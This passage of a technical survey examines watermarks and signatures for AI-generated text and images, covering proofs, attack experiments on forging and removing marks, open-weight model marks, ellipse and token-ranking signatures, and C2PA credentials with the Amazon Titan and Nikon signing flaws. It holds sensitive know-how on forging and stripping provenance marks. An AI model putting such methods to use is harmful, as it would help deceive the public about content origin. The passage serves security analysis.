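Suppose a model writes "The bridge is safe for heavy lorries" in a 500-word block, and someone inserts "not" after "is". If the closeness rule tolerates insertions, deletions and replacements of up to 1% of the words, the editor could make five such changes and the block would still count as close to the original. The detector therefore accepts the altered block, and the definition of forgery does not cover it.

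The concrete schemes by Lin and colleagues would probably reject the inserted "not", but only because Hamming distance compares strings position by position. An inserted word shifts everything after it, so many later positions no longer match. Changing "now" to "not" in "The bridge is now safe" shifts nothing and alters only one letter. Lin and colleagues believe that signatures tolerating insertions and deletions are within reach, and those would accept the inserted "not" too.

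Any rule that allows one mistyped word also allows this change, so a stricter limit on edits doesn't solve the problem. Recovering the source text does help. Anyone who compares the recovered sentence, "The bridge is now safe for heavy lorries", with the altered one can see which word the provider didn't write. A provider accused of spreading the false warning can then answer with evidence that others can reproduce, at least if the verification key is public. However, somebody still has to read both versions, and the detector can't recover the last block.

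Recovery can't expose a forger who leaves the response unchanged but lies about the prompt. *Let Watermarks Speak* (Bai, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot how to cook a steak and what to do after a pet's death, then presents the unaltered cooking advice as the answer about the pet. Bai's scheme hides a hash of the prompt in the response, so the provider can hash the alleged prompt and show that the two hashes differ.

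The scheme also hides a hash of each stretch of text in the next stretch. After a small edit, the hidden bits are still readable but the hash no longer matches, so the detector can report both that the text carries the mark and that someone has changed it. But the detector needs the secret key, so outsiders have to trust the provider on both findings.

### Why public detection is harder for images

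No short formula captures how people judge a picture's appearance. In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects a scheme whose attacker knows everything except the private key.

In one fragile scheme, the provider hashes a picture while ignoring the lowest bit of every colour value, signs the hash, and writes the signature into those lowest bits. No colour value changes by more than one level out of 255, and anyone can check the signature, but ordinary compression destroys it.

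For robustness, Fairoze and colleagues replace the hash with an embedding, a list of numbers from a neural network that should be similar for pictures that look alike. The provider signs the embedding and hides the embedding and signature in the picture with an ordinary robust watermark. The detector extracts them, checks the signature, and compares the signed embedding with a fresh one computed from the picture. Fairoze and colleagues prove that this scheme is robust, unforgeable and publicly detectable, provided that the embedding is secure and the watermark can hold both the embedding and the signature.

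They then tested whether existing embeddings are secure. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, one of the best models, SSCD, scored 0.986 at telling altered copies from unrelated pictures. Against an attacker who had the model and could change each colour value by at most 4 levels out of 255, its score fell to 0.057, far worse than guessing. Such an attacker can make a different picture match a signed embedding, so the signature gives no protection. Apple had put an embedding called NeuralHash on users' devices in 2021 to detect child abuse images, and researchers had soon broken its ability to tell different images apart.

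Despite the paper's title, the theorem is a positive result, showing that the scheme works if its components do. The negative result comes from experiments, which rule out building this design securely with the embedding models tested but don't prove that better models can't exist. The models that performed best on ordinary pictures also resisted the attack somewhat better. Fairoze and colleagues explicitly leave open whether other designs could be secure, although they expect any public detector that relies on deep learning to face similar attacks.

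Lin and colleagues reply that a property-preserving hash avoids the weakness, because its security definition assumes an attacker who knows the hash and chooses the inputs. This works for text, but it is harder for images because counting changed bits is a poor measure of their similarity. Brightening a photograph slightly changes almost every pixel value but leaves the picture looking the same. A hash for the overall numerical distance between two pictures exists under a recently proposed assumption, but Lin and colleagues warn that it may be impractical for pixel values with 256 levels.

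### What a hidden signature costs in length

A signature from ECDSA, a widely used algorithm, is 512 bits long at the standard security level. If each token can carry one usable bit, the signature alone needs at least 512 tokens, or roughly 380 English words. An error-correcting code that doubles the length raises this to 1,024 tokens. The signed block is just as long, so the shortest text that can pass has 2,048 tokens. An excerpt cut at an arbitrary point must have 3,071 tokens, about 2,300 words, to guarantee that it contains two whole consecutive blocks. The green-list detector in the earlier example needed only 200 tokens.

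Fairoze and colleagues give the sizes of three common signatures. The fourth row is the shortest signature in the NIST post-quantum standard.

| Signature | Bits, and tokens at one bit each | Tokens with a code that doubles the length |
|---|---|---|
| BLS | 384 | 768 |
| ECDSA | 512 | 1,024 |
| RSA | 3,072 | 6,144 |
| ML-DSA, smallest version | 19,360 | 38,720 |

If a provider switched from ECDSA to ML-DSA as a precaution after the December disclosure of weaknesses in current cryptography, it would need blocks about 38 times as long. Even the shortest signature is too long for TrustMark, a public image watermark that holds at most about 200 bits. Fairoze and colleagues expect capacities to grow and suggest embedding a database reference in the image until then, but nobody could check the image while the database is offline.

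Some designs carry less than one usable bit per token. The scheme in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) hides one bit in each chunk of text. The model rewrites each chunk until its hash gives the right bit, which takes two attempts on average. With chunks of eight tokens, an ECDSA signature would fill 4,096 tokens.

Tolerating edits takes still more space, because a recoverable signature must contain enough information to locate the changes. If a fraction δ of n bits may change, this information takes at least about H(δ) · n bits, where H is the formula used earlier for the information in a detector's answer. With 16 bits per token and a tolerance of 0.5% of the bits, that is 0.73 bits per token, nearly three quarters of the available space. Adding 512 bits for the signature and 256 for an ordinary hash gives a block of at least 2,800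 tokens, in which an editor could replace about 28. A block of that minimum size has no room for error correction, and a code that doubled the length of the embedded data wouldn't fit in a block of any size. A design that compared whole tokens instead of bits would probably need less space.

### Which schemes exist as software

The 2023 text scheme by Fairoze and colleagues has public code, and its test results matched the proofs. Anyone can check its marks, but like the simplest construction, it doesn't tolerate changes to the signed text. Its proof assumes that every stretch of text of a certain length is somewhat unpredictable. Bai considers this unrealistic for current language models, although Fairoze and colleagues use error correction to handle predictable passages. After experiments on popular models, Bai also reports that the scheme with hidden hashes is practical, but only the provider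 can check its marks.

The papers by Song and Shahabi and by Lin and colleagues contain proofs but no experiments. For images, the 2025 study tested embedding models but not a complete watermark. So none of the implemented schemes combines tolerance for edits with a public verification key.

The proofs show that the chance of forgery is negligible, but they don't give a probability for a particular product. A reviewer of a real system should therefore ask for the block length, the number of errors the code corrects, the signature algorithm, and the share of typical responses that are long and unpredictable enough to carry a signature. The proofs also assume that the software follows the design, its random numbers are good, and the private key stays secret.

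None of these proofs guarantees detection for answers shorter than two blocks, which would include most of what a chatbot writes. A provider could mark short answers with an ordinary watermark, but a forger would then imitate that watermark. The provider would have to make clear that only the signature proves where a text came from.

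## When the attacker has the source code and the model weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, together with the code that runs it. Anyone can then run the model on their own computer, modify it and control how it selects words. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, an analyst assumes that the attacker knows everything except the key. This assumption is a precaution for a chatbot behind a website, but it is true for a released model.

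The principle only helps if something is still secret after the release. The provider may hold a key that was never part of the model, or the original version of weights that it altered before publishing. If the provider hasn't released the weights, they can serve as the secret. These secrets differ in strength and in how easily a provider can replace them after a leak. A provider can generate a new random key in a moment, but it can only replace the weights by switching to a different model.

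### A key held outside the model

When the provider applies the green-list watermark as the model generates text, an attacker who has the weights and the code doesn't need to remove the mark. They can skip the marking step and get unmarked text of the same quality.

The weights give a forger the best possible surrogate model, though they don't reveal the key. In the experiment by Aremu and colleagues, forgers with the provider's own model did clearly better than those with a smaller one.

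Some image watermarks have a proof for an attacker who knows the weights. Designers call them undetectable, meaning that nobody without the key can tell marked pictures from unmarked ones:

|Pr[A^Wat = 1] − Pr[A^Gen = 1]| ≤ negl(λ)

The attacker A chooses prompts and receives either marked pictures (Wat) or unmarked ones (Gen), then outputs 1 or 0. Undetectability means A outputs 1 almost equally often in both cases, so collecting more pictures reveals no common pattern.

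A forger can still copy a watermark onto a new picture without understanding how the watermark works. An image generator makes a picture by refining random noise, and some watermarks are embedded in that starting noise. Anyone with a similar model can estimate the starting noise of a marked picture and use it to generate a new picture that carries the same mark. In the tests in *Reject and Report*, one marked picture was enough. The detectors for two undetectable watermarks accepted 92% to 97% of new pictures forged with the owner's model, and 69% to 87% of those forged with an older related model. Publishing the weights makes this forgery easier, but a forger can do it without them.

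### How Tripwire-WM ties a mark to a picture

The remedy in *Reject and Report* is a scheme called Tripwire-WM, which records in the starting noise what the picture shows. In the main test model, the noise consists of 16,384 numbers, each with a sign (plus or minus) and a magnitude. The two existing watermarks use only the signs, so Tripwire-WM puts its record in the magnitudes:

1. The provider gives the picture an index number that it never reuses and encodes the number in the signs.
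2. The model makes a draft picture from those signs and a set of reference magnitudes, which the provider derives from the index and the key.
3. A hashing network reduces the draft to a 128-bit description. Its designers trained it to give similar descriptions to pictures made from the same prompt and different ones to pictures made from different prompts.
4. The provider adds error correction, encrypts the description and writes it into the magnitudes.
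5. The model makes the final picture from the same signs and the new magnitudes.

The detector estimates the noise behind a picture and reads the index and the recorded description from it. It then runs the hashing network on the picture itself to get a second description. If the two descriptions agree closely enough, the detector labels the picture "Watermarked". Otherwise it labels the picture "Forged", because the noise came from the provider's model but the picture shows something else. The owner can then use the index to find the genuine picture the forger started from.

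Writing into the magnitudes must not make the noise look unusual. To write a 0, the provider keeps the reference magnitude a. To write a 1, it replaces a with its counterpart at the other end of the distribution:

Flip(a) = F⁻¹(1 − F(a))

Here F(a) is the share of magnitudes smaller than a. A magnitude of 1.64, which is larger than 90% of the others, becomes 0.13, which is larger than only 10%. The overall distribution stays exactly the same, so Tripwire-WM is as undetectable as the watermark underneath it. It also has that watermark's weaknesses, and other researchers recently found some in one of the codes it uses. The draft doubles the time it takes to make a picture, from 3 to 6 seconds on the graphics card used in the tests.

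### Forgeries accepted and genuine pictures rejected

The table gives results for a forger who has the owner's model. The ranges cover the two underlying watermarks. One set of prompts is everyday captions, and the other is prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion, which resemble the hashing network's training data less than the captions do.

| | Everyday captions | Stable Diffusion prompts |
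|---|---|---|
| Genuine pictures accepted | 99.0–99.6% | 99.2–99.6% |
| Genuine pictures flagged as forged | 0.4–1.0% | 0.3–0.7% |
| Forged new pictures accepted without Tripwire-WM | 95.6–96.9% | 92.2–94.7% |
| Forged new pictures accepted with Tripwire-WM | 1.4–1.8% | 11.3–13.4% |
| Forged new pictures flagged | 93.9–94.3% | 78.3–81.9% |
| Real photographs with a transferred mark accepted | 0% | 0% |
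| Real photographs with a transferred mark flagged | 100% | 100% |

SemBind, the closest earlier defence, accepted 17% to 61% of the new pictures and never reported a forgery. The photograph tests used only 100 forgeries for each combination of watermark and prompt set, so zero acceptances is still compatible with a true acceptance rate of about 3%.

Genuine pictures also have to survive ordinary processing. After JPEG compression, 94% to 97.5% passed. In the worst case, after a neural network had compressed and rebuilt the pictures, 85.5% passed. Most of that loss comes from the underlying watermark, which passed 85.9% when used alone. The detector flagged at most 1% of processed genuine pictures as forged.

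When forgeries are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most alerts false. Suppose a service checks 100,000 marked pictures, of which 100 are forged. With the best figures for everyday captions, it would flag 94 forgeries and about 400 genuine pictures, so only about one flagged picture in five would be forged. An alert is a good reason to investigate a picture, but it isn't enough evidence to accuse someone of forgery.

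The recorded description is also coarse. It distinguishes broad kinds of subject, such as dogs and cats, but not individuals of the same kind. A forger can therefore get past the detector by swapping one person for another in the same scene, which may be enough for libel. With the Stable Diffusion prompts, the detector accepted 4% of forged pictures when their prompts were least like the original and about 25% when they were most like it.

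### The hashing network as a second secret

Tripwire-WM stays secure when the generator's weights are public, but not when the hashing network is. The network reads its input through three public image encoders, and both its own weights and the choice of encoders have to stay secret. *Reject and Report* measures what happens as a forger learns more, using one of the two watermarks and everyday captions:

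| What the forger knows about the hashing network | Forgeries accepted, at most |
|---|---|
| One of the three encoders | 9.2% |
| All three encoders | 60.2% |
| The whole network | 82.6% |

An extra check reduced the last two figures to zero, but attackers have got around similar checks elsewhere, and nobody has yet tested this one against a forger who knows about it.

The designers argue that an owner can keep the choice of encoders secret because dozens are available. This is a weak secret, because choosing three encoders out of 40 gives only 9,880 combinations, or about 13 bits, while cryptographic keys commonly have 128 bits or more. The designers also suggest that the owner train encoders privately, which is better, although nobody can calculate how much protection it adds.

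The results also assume that the forger can't query the verifier, which a provider bound by the EU Code's rules on public detectors could not guarantee.

### Marks built into released weights

A provider that wants to mark the output of a released model has to put the mark in the weights, because users who control how the model runs can omit any separate marking step. *OpenMarkX* (2025), which describes a platform for such watermarks, gives this reason.

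When a watermark is built into released model weights, anyone who runs them can produce marked text without knowing a secret. Detecting the watermark is therefore evidence of which model wrote a text, but not of who ran it. The provider can't use it to show that a libel came from its own service, so research on these watermarks concentrates on removal.

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) presented the first scheme of this kind with a proof that it is "unremovable". The last layer of a language model can include one adjustable number per token, called a bias, which makes that token more or less likely everywhere. The provider adds a small random amount to each bias and keeps the list of amounts as its key. To check a text, the detector adds up the amounts for the distinct tokens in it. Marked text tends to contain tokens with positive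 amounts, so its total is high.

Christ and colleagues define "unremovable" through a game in which the attacker receives the marked model and hands back another one. The attacker wins if the new model is unmarked and its quality is still acceptable. Someone able to train a good model alone would always win, so the proof covers only attackers with limited knowledge. It assumes that, after seeing the marked biases, the attacker's best guess about the originals is a normal distribution centred on the marked values, which means the attacker does not know in which direction the provider moved each bias.

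Under that assumption, removing the mark requires a much larger change than adding it did. For n tokens, adding random amounts of typical size ε to the biases moves them a total distance of about ε√n, while removing the mark requires moving them about εn/√(log n). With 50,000 tokens, and ignoring constant factors, that is nearly 60 times as far, which would ruin the text.

The assumption fails if the attacker can get the original model. It also fails if the original model had no such biases, since the attacker then knows that every original value was zero. *OpenMarkX* notes that many open models omit these biases, which makes the mark easy to find and remove. The proof for detection from text also assumes that the attacker changes only the biases.

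Christ and colleagues tested the scheme on two very old open models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B. With ε at 0.5 or more, the detector found at least 80% of marked responses of about 300 tokens. The simulated attacker then added more random noise to the biases. With ε at 1 and noise twice as large as the mark, the quality score fell to 0 out of 100, compared with 60 for the unmarked model, but the detector still found at least half of the responses.

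Those results agree with the theorem but don't test its assumption, because random noise is what an attacker with no better information would try. The numerical guarantee is also weak for short texts. With ε at 0.3 and 100 different tokens, which is more than most responses contained, it still allows the detector to miss up to 44% of marked texts.

### What happens to the mark when people modify the model

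After an open model is released, people routinely compress it to save memory, fine-tune it (train it further) on their own data, or merge several versions by combining their weights. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found that existing marks generally did not survive these changes, although compression did little harm.

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, designed a mark that lasts longer. They alter the model's last layer so that it favours different green lists depending on the meaning of the text so far. The secret is the original last layer, which the provider keeps. The detector compares how likely each token is under the two versions:

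score = (1/T) · Σ log(p_marked / p_original)

The sum runs over all T tokens. The score is higher if the marked model was more likely than the original to write that text. Only someone with the original weights can compute the score, so the provider has to run the detector. The method therefore can't protect a model whose original weights are already public.

Bakshi and colleagues also acknowledge that the score's typical value on unmarked text depends on who or what wrote the text, so no single threshold guarantees a given false positive rate for every source. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of news articles could wrongly flag a larger or smaller share of student essays.

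On unmodified models, the detector found almost all marked texts of 200 tokens. After another language model paraphrased the texts, the detector still found 91% of those from Llama-2-7B and 79% of those from Mistral-7B, compared with 72% for the 2024 scheme on both models. The table shows the results for modified models.

| Change after release | Watermark tested | Marked texts still detected |
|---|---|---|
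| Compression to 4 or 8 bits | OpenStamp, 200 tokens | 100% |
| Compression to 8 bits, or removal of 30% of the weights | OpenStamp, 64 tokens | 86–95% |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | OpenStamp | 100% of news texts, 70% of answers to instructions |
| 500 steps of fine-tuning on web text | OpenStamp, 64 tokens | 29% and 12% on two models |
| Fine-tuning on German or mathematics | Green list trained into the weights | 15–25% in the new subject, 28–40% elsewhere |

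The 64-token results come from *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026). Short texts carry less evidence, which probably explains part of the difference from Bakshi and colleagues' results. Bakshi and colleagues also found that every mark they tested weakened as fine-tuning continued.

Shekhar and colleagues explain why some changes do more damage than others. Let d be the amount by which the watermark raises each token's score, and r the amount by which the later modification raises it. The average evidence per token then changes by approximately:

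Cov(d, r)

The covariance is negative if the modification tends to lower the scores of tokens that the watermark raised. A small modification can therefore weaken the watermark a lot if it lowers those scores, while a larger one may weaken it only a little. This estimate closely tracked the average loss of evidence measured after fine-tuning.

They also derived an upper limit on how many marked texts the detector would miss after a modification. The limit was 100% in all eight cases they certified, so it did not guarantee that the detector would catch any marked text. For now, a provider can only use measured detection rates to judge how long such a mark will last.

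Merging a marked model with others can erase the mark even if nobody intends it. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts more than 40,000 merged models. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) simulate a merge at every step while training the mark into the model. Compared with ordinary training, this raised detection after merging by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. Before merging, the two versions were about equally detectable, so the gain didn't come from a stronger mark. The experiments cover users who merge models for ordinary reasons, and are weaker evidence about an attacker who can keep modifying the model to remove the mark.

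The first draft of the EU Code suggested that open-weight models carry marks encoded during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI generated content* describes a softer final version, which encourages providers of standalone models to add marks at the model level but doesn't require them to. Keeping this voluntary seems reasonable on this evidence, because a mark in the weights can identify text from people who use a model as released, but a missing mark reveals very little about where a text came from.

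### Ellipse signatures: the weights as the secret

If the provider keeps the weights private, the model's output can identify it without any added mark. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes how. Near the end of the calculation, almost every modern model rescales its internal list of numbers to a fixed length, which places it on a sphere. The last layer then stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions. The model's scores for the next token always lie on this ellipse, which is different for each model.

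A verifier checks an output by reversing the stretching and rotation and testing whether the result lies on the sphere. This requires the parameters of the last layer, but not the prompt or the rest of the model. In tests on open models, the correct model always fitted best by several orders of magnitude, even when compared with a checkpoint from late in its own training.

An ellipse signature, which is not a digital signature, exists only in a model's log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next token. Ordinary text, such as a screenshot or a copied paragraph, doesn't contain these numbers. The provider's API has to reveal them for at least as many tokens as the model's hidden size d, the length of the list of numbers the model uses internally to represent each token. In October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider whose API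 allowed this, and only for a few models.

The most obvious way to forge the signature is to work out the ellipse from the API's answers. That takes about d²/2 complete outputs. Since an API may reveal only a few numbers at a time, the number of queries grows roughly as d³ log d. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost at September 2025 prices:

| Model | Hidden size | Outputs needed | Cost of the queries |
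|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | At most 4,650 (estimated) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, priced like gpt-4-turbo | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

The attacker then has to calculate the ellipse, which takes time proportional to d⁶ with the best known method that is sure to return an ellipse. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this would take thousands of years on 64 processors for a typical model with 70 billion parameters, but they extrapolated from ellipses of at most 256 dimensions and advise treating the estimate with caution.

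### Why polynomial cost is weaker than cryptographic security

Doubling a model's hidden size, d, makes a d⁶ calculation take 64 times as long. Adding six bits to a cryptographic key has the same effect on an attacker who must try every key and adds almost no work for the defender, whereas doubling the hidden size requires training a new and much larger model. The forgery game described earlier treats any polynomial-time attack as feasible, so a scheme that a d⁶ calculation can break is insecure under that definition, however long the calculation takes today.

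A better algorithm could also remove most of the protection. Finlayson and colleagues put the theoretical minimum for one family of fitting methods at d⁴. For a hidden size of 8,192, d⁶ is 67 million times larger than d⁴, so a calculation of 5,000 years would take about 40 minutes if the constant factors stayed the same. Nobody knows of such an algorithm, but nobody has proved that a forger needs to calculate the ellipse at all, so Finlayson and colleagues claim only "forgery resistance".

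The paper compares an ellipse signature to a message authentication code, in which the signer and the verifier share one secret key. Anyone who can check an ellipse signature therefore has what they need to forge one. A provider could give its ellipse to a third party, who could then help settle whether the model had produced a disputed output, but both sides would have to trust that party. The check also covers each generation step separately, so it doesn't by itself show that the steps belong together in one response.

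### Token rankings

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) describes a signature that needs less information from the API, only the order of the tokens from most to least likely, without their probabilities. A model's last layer can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible orders. In a toy example with seven tokens and a hidden size of three, it can produce 352 of the 5,040 orders, or about 7%. With a real vocabulary, the fraction is so small that two different models are extremely unlikely to share a full ranking.

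Short rankings don't identify a model, since many models could produce the same top five tokens. For Pythia-70M, a small open model, the list had to contain about 370 tokens to distinguish it from a close relative. For one ranking from Olmo 3 8B, it took 2,481 tokens to rule out the version with further training. Full rankings create another risk, because an attacker can use them to approximately reconstruct the last layer. The copy is too inaccurate to forge the signature, but it still leaks private information about the model. The paper suggests that a list as long as the model's hidden size is a reasonable compromise.

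The main theorem shows that building a last layer that can produce a given set of rankings is at least as hard as any problem in NP, a class that includes many problems with no known efficient solution. This holds even if the attacker has every ranking the model can produce.

However, the theorem covers only the worst case. Assuming the hardest problems in NP have no efficient solution, no efficient method solves every instance, but a particular model's instance could still be easy. Cryptographic keys need to be hard to break in nearly every case, and nobody knows whether this problem is hard on average. In a small experiment with a hidden size of 64, one standard fitting method usually failed once it had more than 50 rankings to match. This result is encouraging, but the experiment tested only that method.

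The theorem also covers only forging parameters, which means finding a substitute last layer with the same possible rankings. Forging parameters would be enough to frame a provider, but a single false ranking that passes the check may be enough too. Finlayson and colleagues leave open whether an attacker can forge outputs directly, for both rankings and ellipses.

The theorem addresses something close to what Goldwasser and colleagues call a universal forgery, while digital signatures are usually meant to rule out even an existential one. "Unforgeable" in the paper's title is therefore a weaker claim than it would be for a digital signature. The result is better suited to testing whether supposedly leaked weights are real. If the weights can't produce the rankings that the API returns, they aren't the provider's current weights.

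Both kinds of signature lose their protection once the provider releases the weights or someone leaks them, because anyone can then compute valid outputs. Very small changes to the weights also break them. After a single training step that changed no weight in Pythia-70M by more than about 0.0001, the model could no longer produce any of the 100 full rankings tested. To check old records, a provider would therefore have to keep the last layer of every version it had offered.

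### The three cases compared

| Where the secret is | Forgery | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| In a key outside the model | The weights don't reveal the key, but they help a forger transfer a mark. Tripwire-WM accepted 0–13% of such forgeries while its hashing network stayed secret, and up to 83% when it leaked | Unnecessary, because the attacker can generate unmarked content |
| In the original weights or the list of changes, with the marked weights released | Anyone who runs the model can produce marked text | The mark mostly survives compression, but brief fine-tuning reduced detection to 12–29% in one test |
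| In the weights themselves, which stay private | Recovering an ellipse takes polynomial time but is expensive for large models. Forging ranking parameters is hard in the worst case, and forging single outputs is an open question. Release of the weights ends the protection | Easy, because ordinary text doesn't carry the signature and altering the numbers or rankings breaks it |

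## Signed metadata, protection of the private key and misuse of the signer

The signer's private key is the only secret in signed metadata, because C2PA publishes its format and anyone can run the checking software. Attackers can target the file, the key or the device that signs, so they rarely need to break the signature itself.

### How a credential binds a claim to a file

C2PA calls the signed record a manifest and the statements in it, such as which camera took the picture, assertions. According to its specification, *Content Credentials*, the signing software combines the assertions with other information into a single claim and signs it, producing the claim signature. If someone later changes an assertion, it no longer matches the signed claim. The software can also send a hash to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed statement of the time.

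A valid signature by itself shows only that somebody held the matching private key. To identify the key's owner, the signer obtains a certificate, in which a certificate authority states that the key belongs to a particular organisation or product. C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities it accepts. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that a conforming product's certificate must trace back to this list, and that conforming checking tools must consult it. C2PA keeps a separate list for time-stamping authorities, and C2PA (2025) places both lists under its conformance program.

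C2PA is still replacing the interim trust list, which it froze on 1 January 2026. Checking tools may consult both the old and new lists if they show users which list a signer is on. Two tools that work as intended can therefore disagree about the same file, so a security analysis should name the trust list and the specification version.

A valid signature, even from a listed signer, doesn't show that the picture is truthful or that the recorded history is complete. If someone crops a photograph in software that doesn't support C2PA and then opens it in software that does, the new signer implicitly vouches for the unrecorded crop.

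When an editor pastes a signed photograph into a composite picture, the software checks the photograph's credential and stores the result, but usually not the original photograph. C2PA acknowledges that someone who checks the composite later can't recompute the hash of the pasted photograph and has to rely on the stored result.

### Ways around a sound signature

| What the attacker does | Result of a later check | Is it a forgery? | Main protection |
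|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the record | There is no credential to check | No, it is removal | A watermark or fingerprint that leads to a stored copy |
| Obtains the private key | Valid until revocation, and sometimes afterwards | Yes, but no proof of unforgeability covers it | Secure hardware and revocation |
| Gets the genuine signer to sign misleading content | Valid | No | Limits on what the signer will sign |

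The last row isn't a forgery because the forgery game excludes anything the signer signed, regardless of how the picture got into the camera. The public is still deceived, even though the proof that nobody can forge the camera's signature remains correct.

This definition suits a notary better than a camera, because people take a camera's signature to mean that the scene was in front of the lens. That conclusion also requires that the camera sign only what it photographed. A threat model for signed metadata should therefore state what the signer checks before it signs.

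Someone can mislead people even with a camera that works correctly by pointing it at a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* addresses this by checking that the subject was real and three-dimensional. The check wouldn't expose a staged scene, since actors are three-dimensional too. As of December 2026, the service covers only still images.

### Amazon's Titan watermark

Amazon's case involved a watermark, but part of the problem was which pictures the company's own system marked. In April 2024, AWS (2024), Amazon's cloud computing business, made a detector generally available for the invisible watermark on pictures from its Titan Image Generator. Later that year, Wickens and Schulz (2024), researchers at the security company HiddenLayer, reported in *Attack on AWS Bedrock’s ‘Titan’* that someone with access to the generator and the detector could add the mark to pictures Titan hadn't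 made and remove it from pictures it had, without the key or the model's weights. The detector gave a marked real photograph its highest confidence rating. The researchers showed individual examples but reported no overall success rate, and copying the mark to an unrelated picture didn't always work.

AWS confirmed the problem in a statement that Wickens and Schulz reproduce. On 13 September 2024, it changed the system to mark only the areas of a picture that Titan had modified. This implies that Titan had previously marked areas it hadn't modified, even when nobody was attacking it. Unlike a photo from a misled camera, the result of the attack was a full forgery, because the attackers could mark pictures that Amazon's system never produced.

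The statement doesn't mention pictures marked before the repair. Anyone relying on a positive result for an older picture should ask whether the detector still accepts the old form of the mark.

A week after the repair, AWS added signed C2PA metadata to Titan's pictures, according to its *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2024). Someone who forges the watermark still doesn't have Amazon's signature, so a picture with the watermark but no credential deserves a closer look. It may still be genuine, since many ordinary tools delete credentials.

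### Nikon's authenticity service

Nikon introduced C2PA signing on 27 August 2025 with new firmware for its Z6III camera. It had promoted the service mainly to media organizations and creators who need a high level of trustworthiness. Eight days later, it confirmed a fault. Nikon acknowledged "an issue" and suspended the service in a notice on its website, which is quoted in Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service* and Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025).

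The photographer Adam Horshack found that Nikon's Z6 III would sign pictures it shouldn't. *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* (heise online) describes the flaw as misuse of an ordinary camera function, so nobody had to break the cryptography. Horshack later got the camera to sign a wholly AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

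Later that month, Nikon emailed its users that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension, including those of honest photographers. The email, quoted by PetaPixel, warns that credentials on existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

Suspending the service stopped new cameras from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until it next connected to Nikon's cloud. Nikon's manual page *New Setup Menu Item* notes that a camera that stays offline after a revocation still displays its certificate as valid.

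Revocation also works only if the checking tool looks for it, and the available tools didn't do so by default. Horshack's pictures correctly failed when he forced the check but passed otherwise, and heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites still accepted them. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and he asked the developers of one widely used tool to turn the check on by default.

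### Keeping the key and controlling its use

A signer can keep its private key in a hardware security module, a device that computes signatures internally and is built never to release the key. This makes the key hard to copy, but an attacker who can send requests to the module can still obtain signatures, so the module does little against a flaw like Nikon's. The signer also has to control which software and employees may request a signature, and record what they sign. Bribing an employee could well cost less than the $50,000 limit in the five-tier framework described earlier.

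C2PA grades products by two assurance levels. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* defines a product's level as the degree of confidence that the claims it signs reflect its intended behaviour. Applicants must describe how they generate and store keys and how they guard against misconfiguration, abuse and exploitation. Level 2 requires stricter controls, including hardware-backed protection, according to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate vendor SSL.com.

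The signing certificate records the assurance level. An installation may have a lower level than the maximum C2PA allows for the product, so a reviewer should read the level from the certificate in the file rather than the product's listing. Even Level 2 does not guarantee that a picture is truthful, because a product working as intended can still photograph a screen showing a fake image.

The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to keep their private keys confidential, with an exception for local deployment. The exception is understandable, because a program that signs on a user's own computer without contacting the provider needs a key on that computer, and the owner may be able to extract the key or make the program misuse it. But if users can get at the key, a valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since it was signed and gives little evidence of who signed it.

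Giving each installation its own key limits the damage if one key is extracted. Each Nikon camera imports its own certificate, so the issuer can revoke the certificate of a compromised camera without affecting the others. Separate keys didn't help in September 2025, because the fault was in firmware that all the cameras shared.

### Content signed before a compromise

Suppose a thief copies a signing key on 1 June and the signer discovers the theft on 10 June. The thief can write any date into a manifest. Without independent evidence of the time, nobody can distinguish a photograph the signer signed in May from one the thief signed in July and backdated to May, so the signer has to either disown both or accept both.

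A trusted timestamp separates signatures made before a key was stolen from the thief's forgeries, because the thief can't get the time-stamping authority to certify a past date. C2PA notes that revocation can apply to some of a key's signatures according to their timestamps. If a key is stolen on 1 June and the signer responds on 10 June, the signer could revoke every signature from 1 June onwards and keep those on the photographs from May. This would also invalidate the signer's own signatures from 1 to 10 June. A signer who can't tell when the theft happened has to choose an earlier date and invalidate more genuine signatures.

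The Content Authenticity Initiative explains that a timestamp lets a tool confirm that a certificate was valid at the moment of signing, even if the issuer has since revoked it, so the tool doesn't need to look up its current status. This is reasonable for a certificate that has expired, but risky after a key is stolen. Suppose a key is stolen on 1 June and its certificate is still officially valid on 5 June. A forgery time-stamped on 5 June would pass unless the tool learned of a revocation backdated to 1 June. The tool would also accept an AI picture that a faulty camera signed and time-stamped before anyone noticed the fault.

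The problem could last longer in composite pictures. If an editor pasted in an affected photograph before the revocation, the new file contains a record that the photograph's credential passed validation. A careful tool would recheck the status of that photograph's certificate.

### An audit of video generation services

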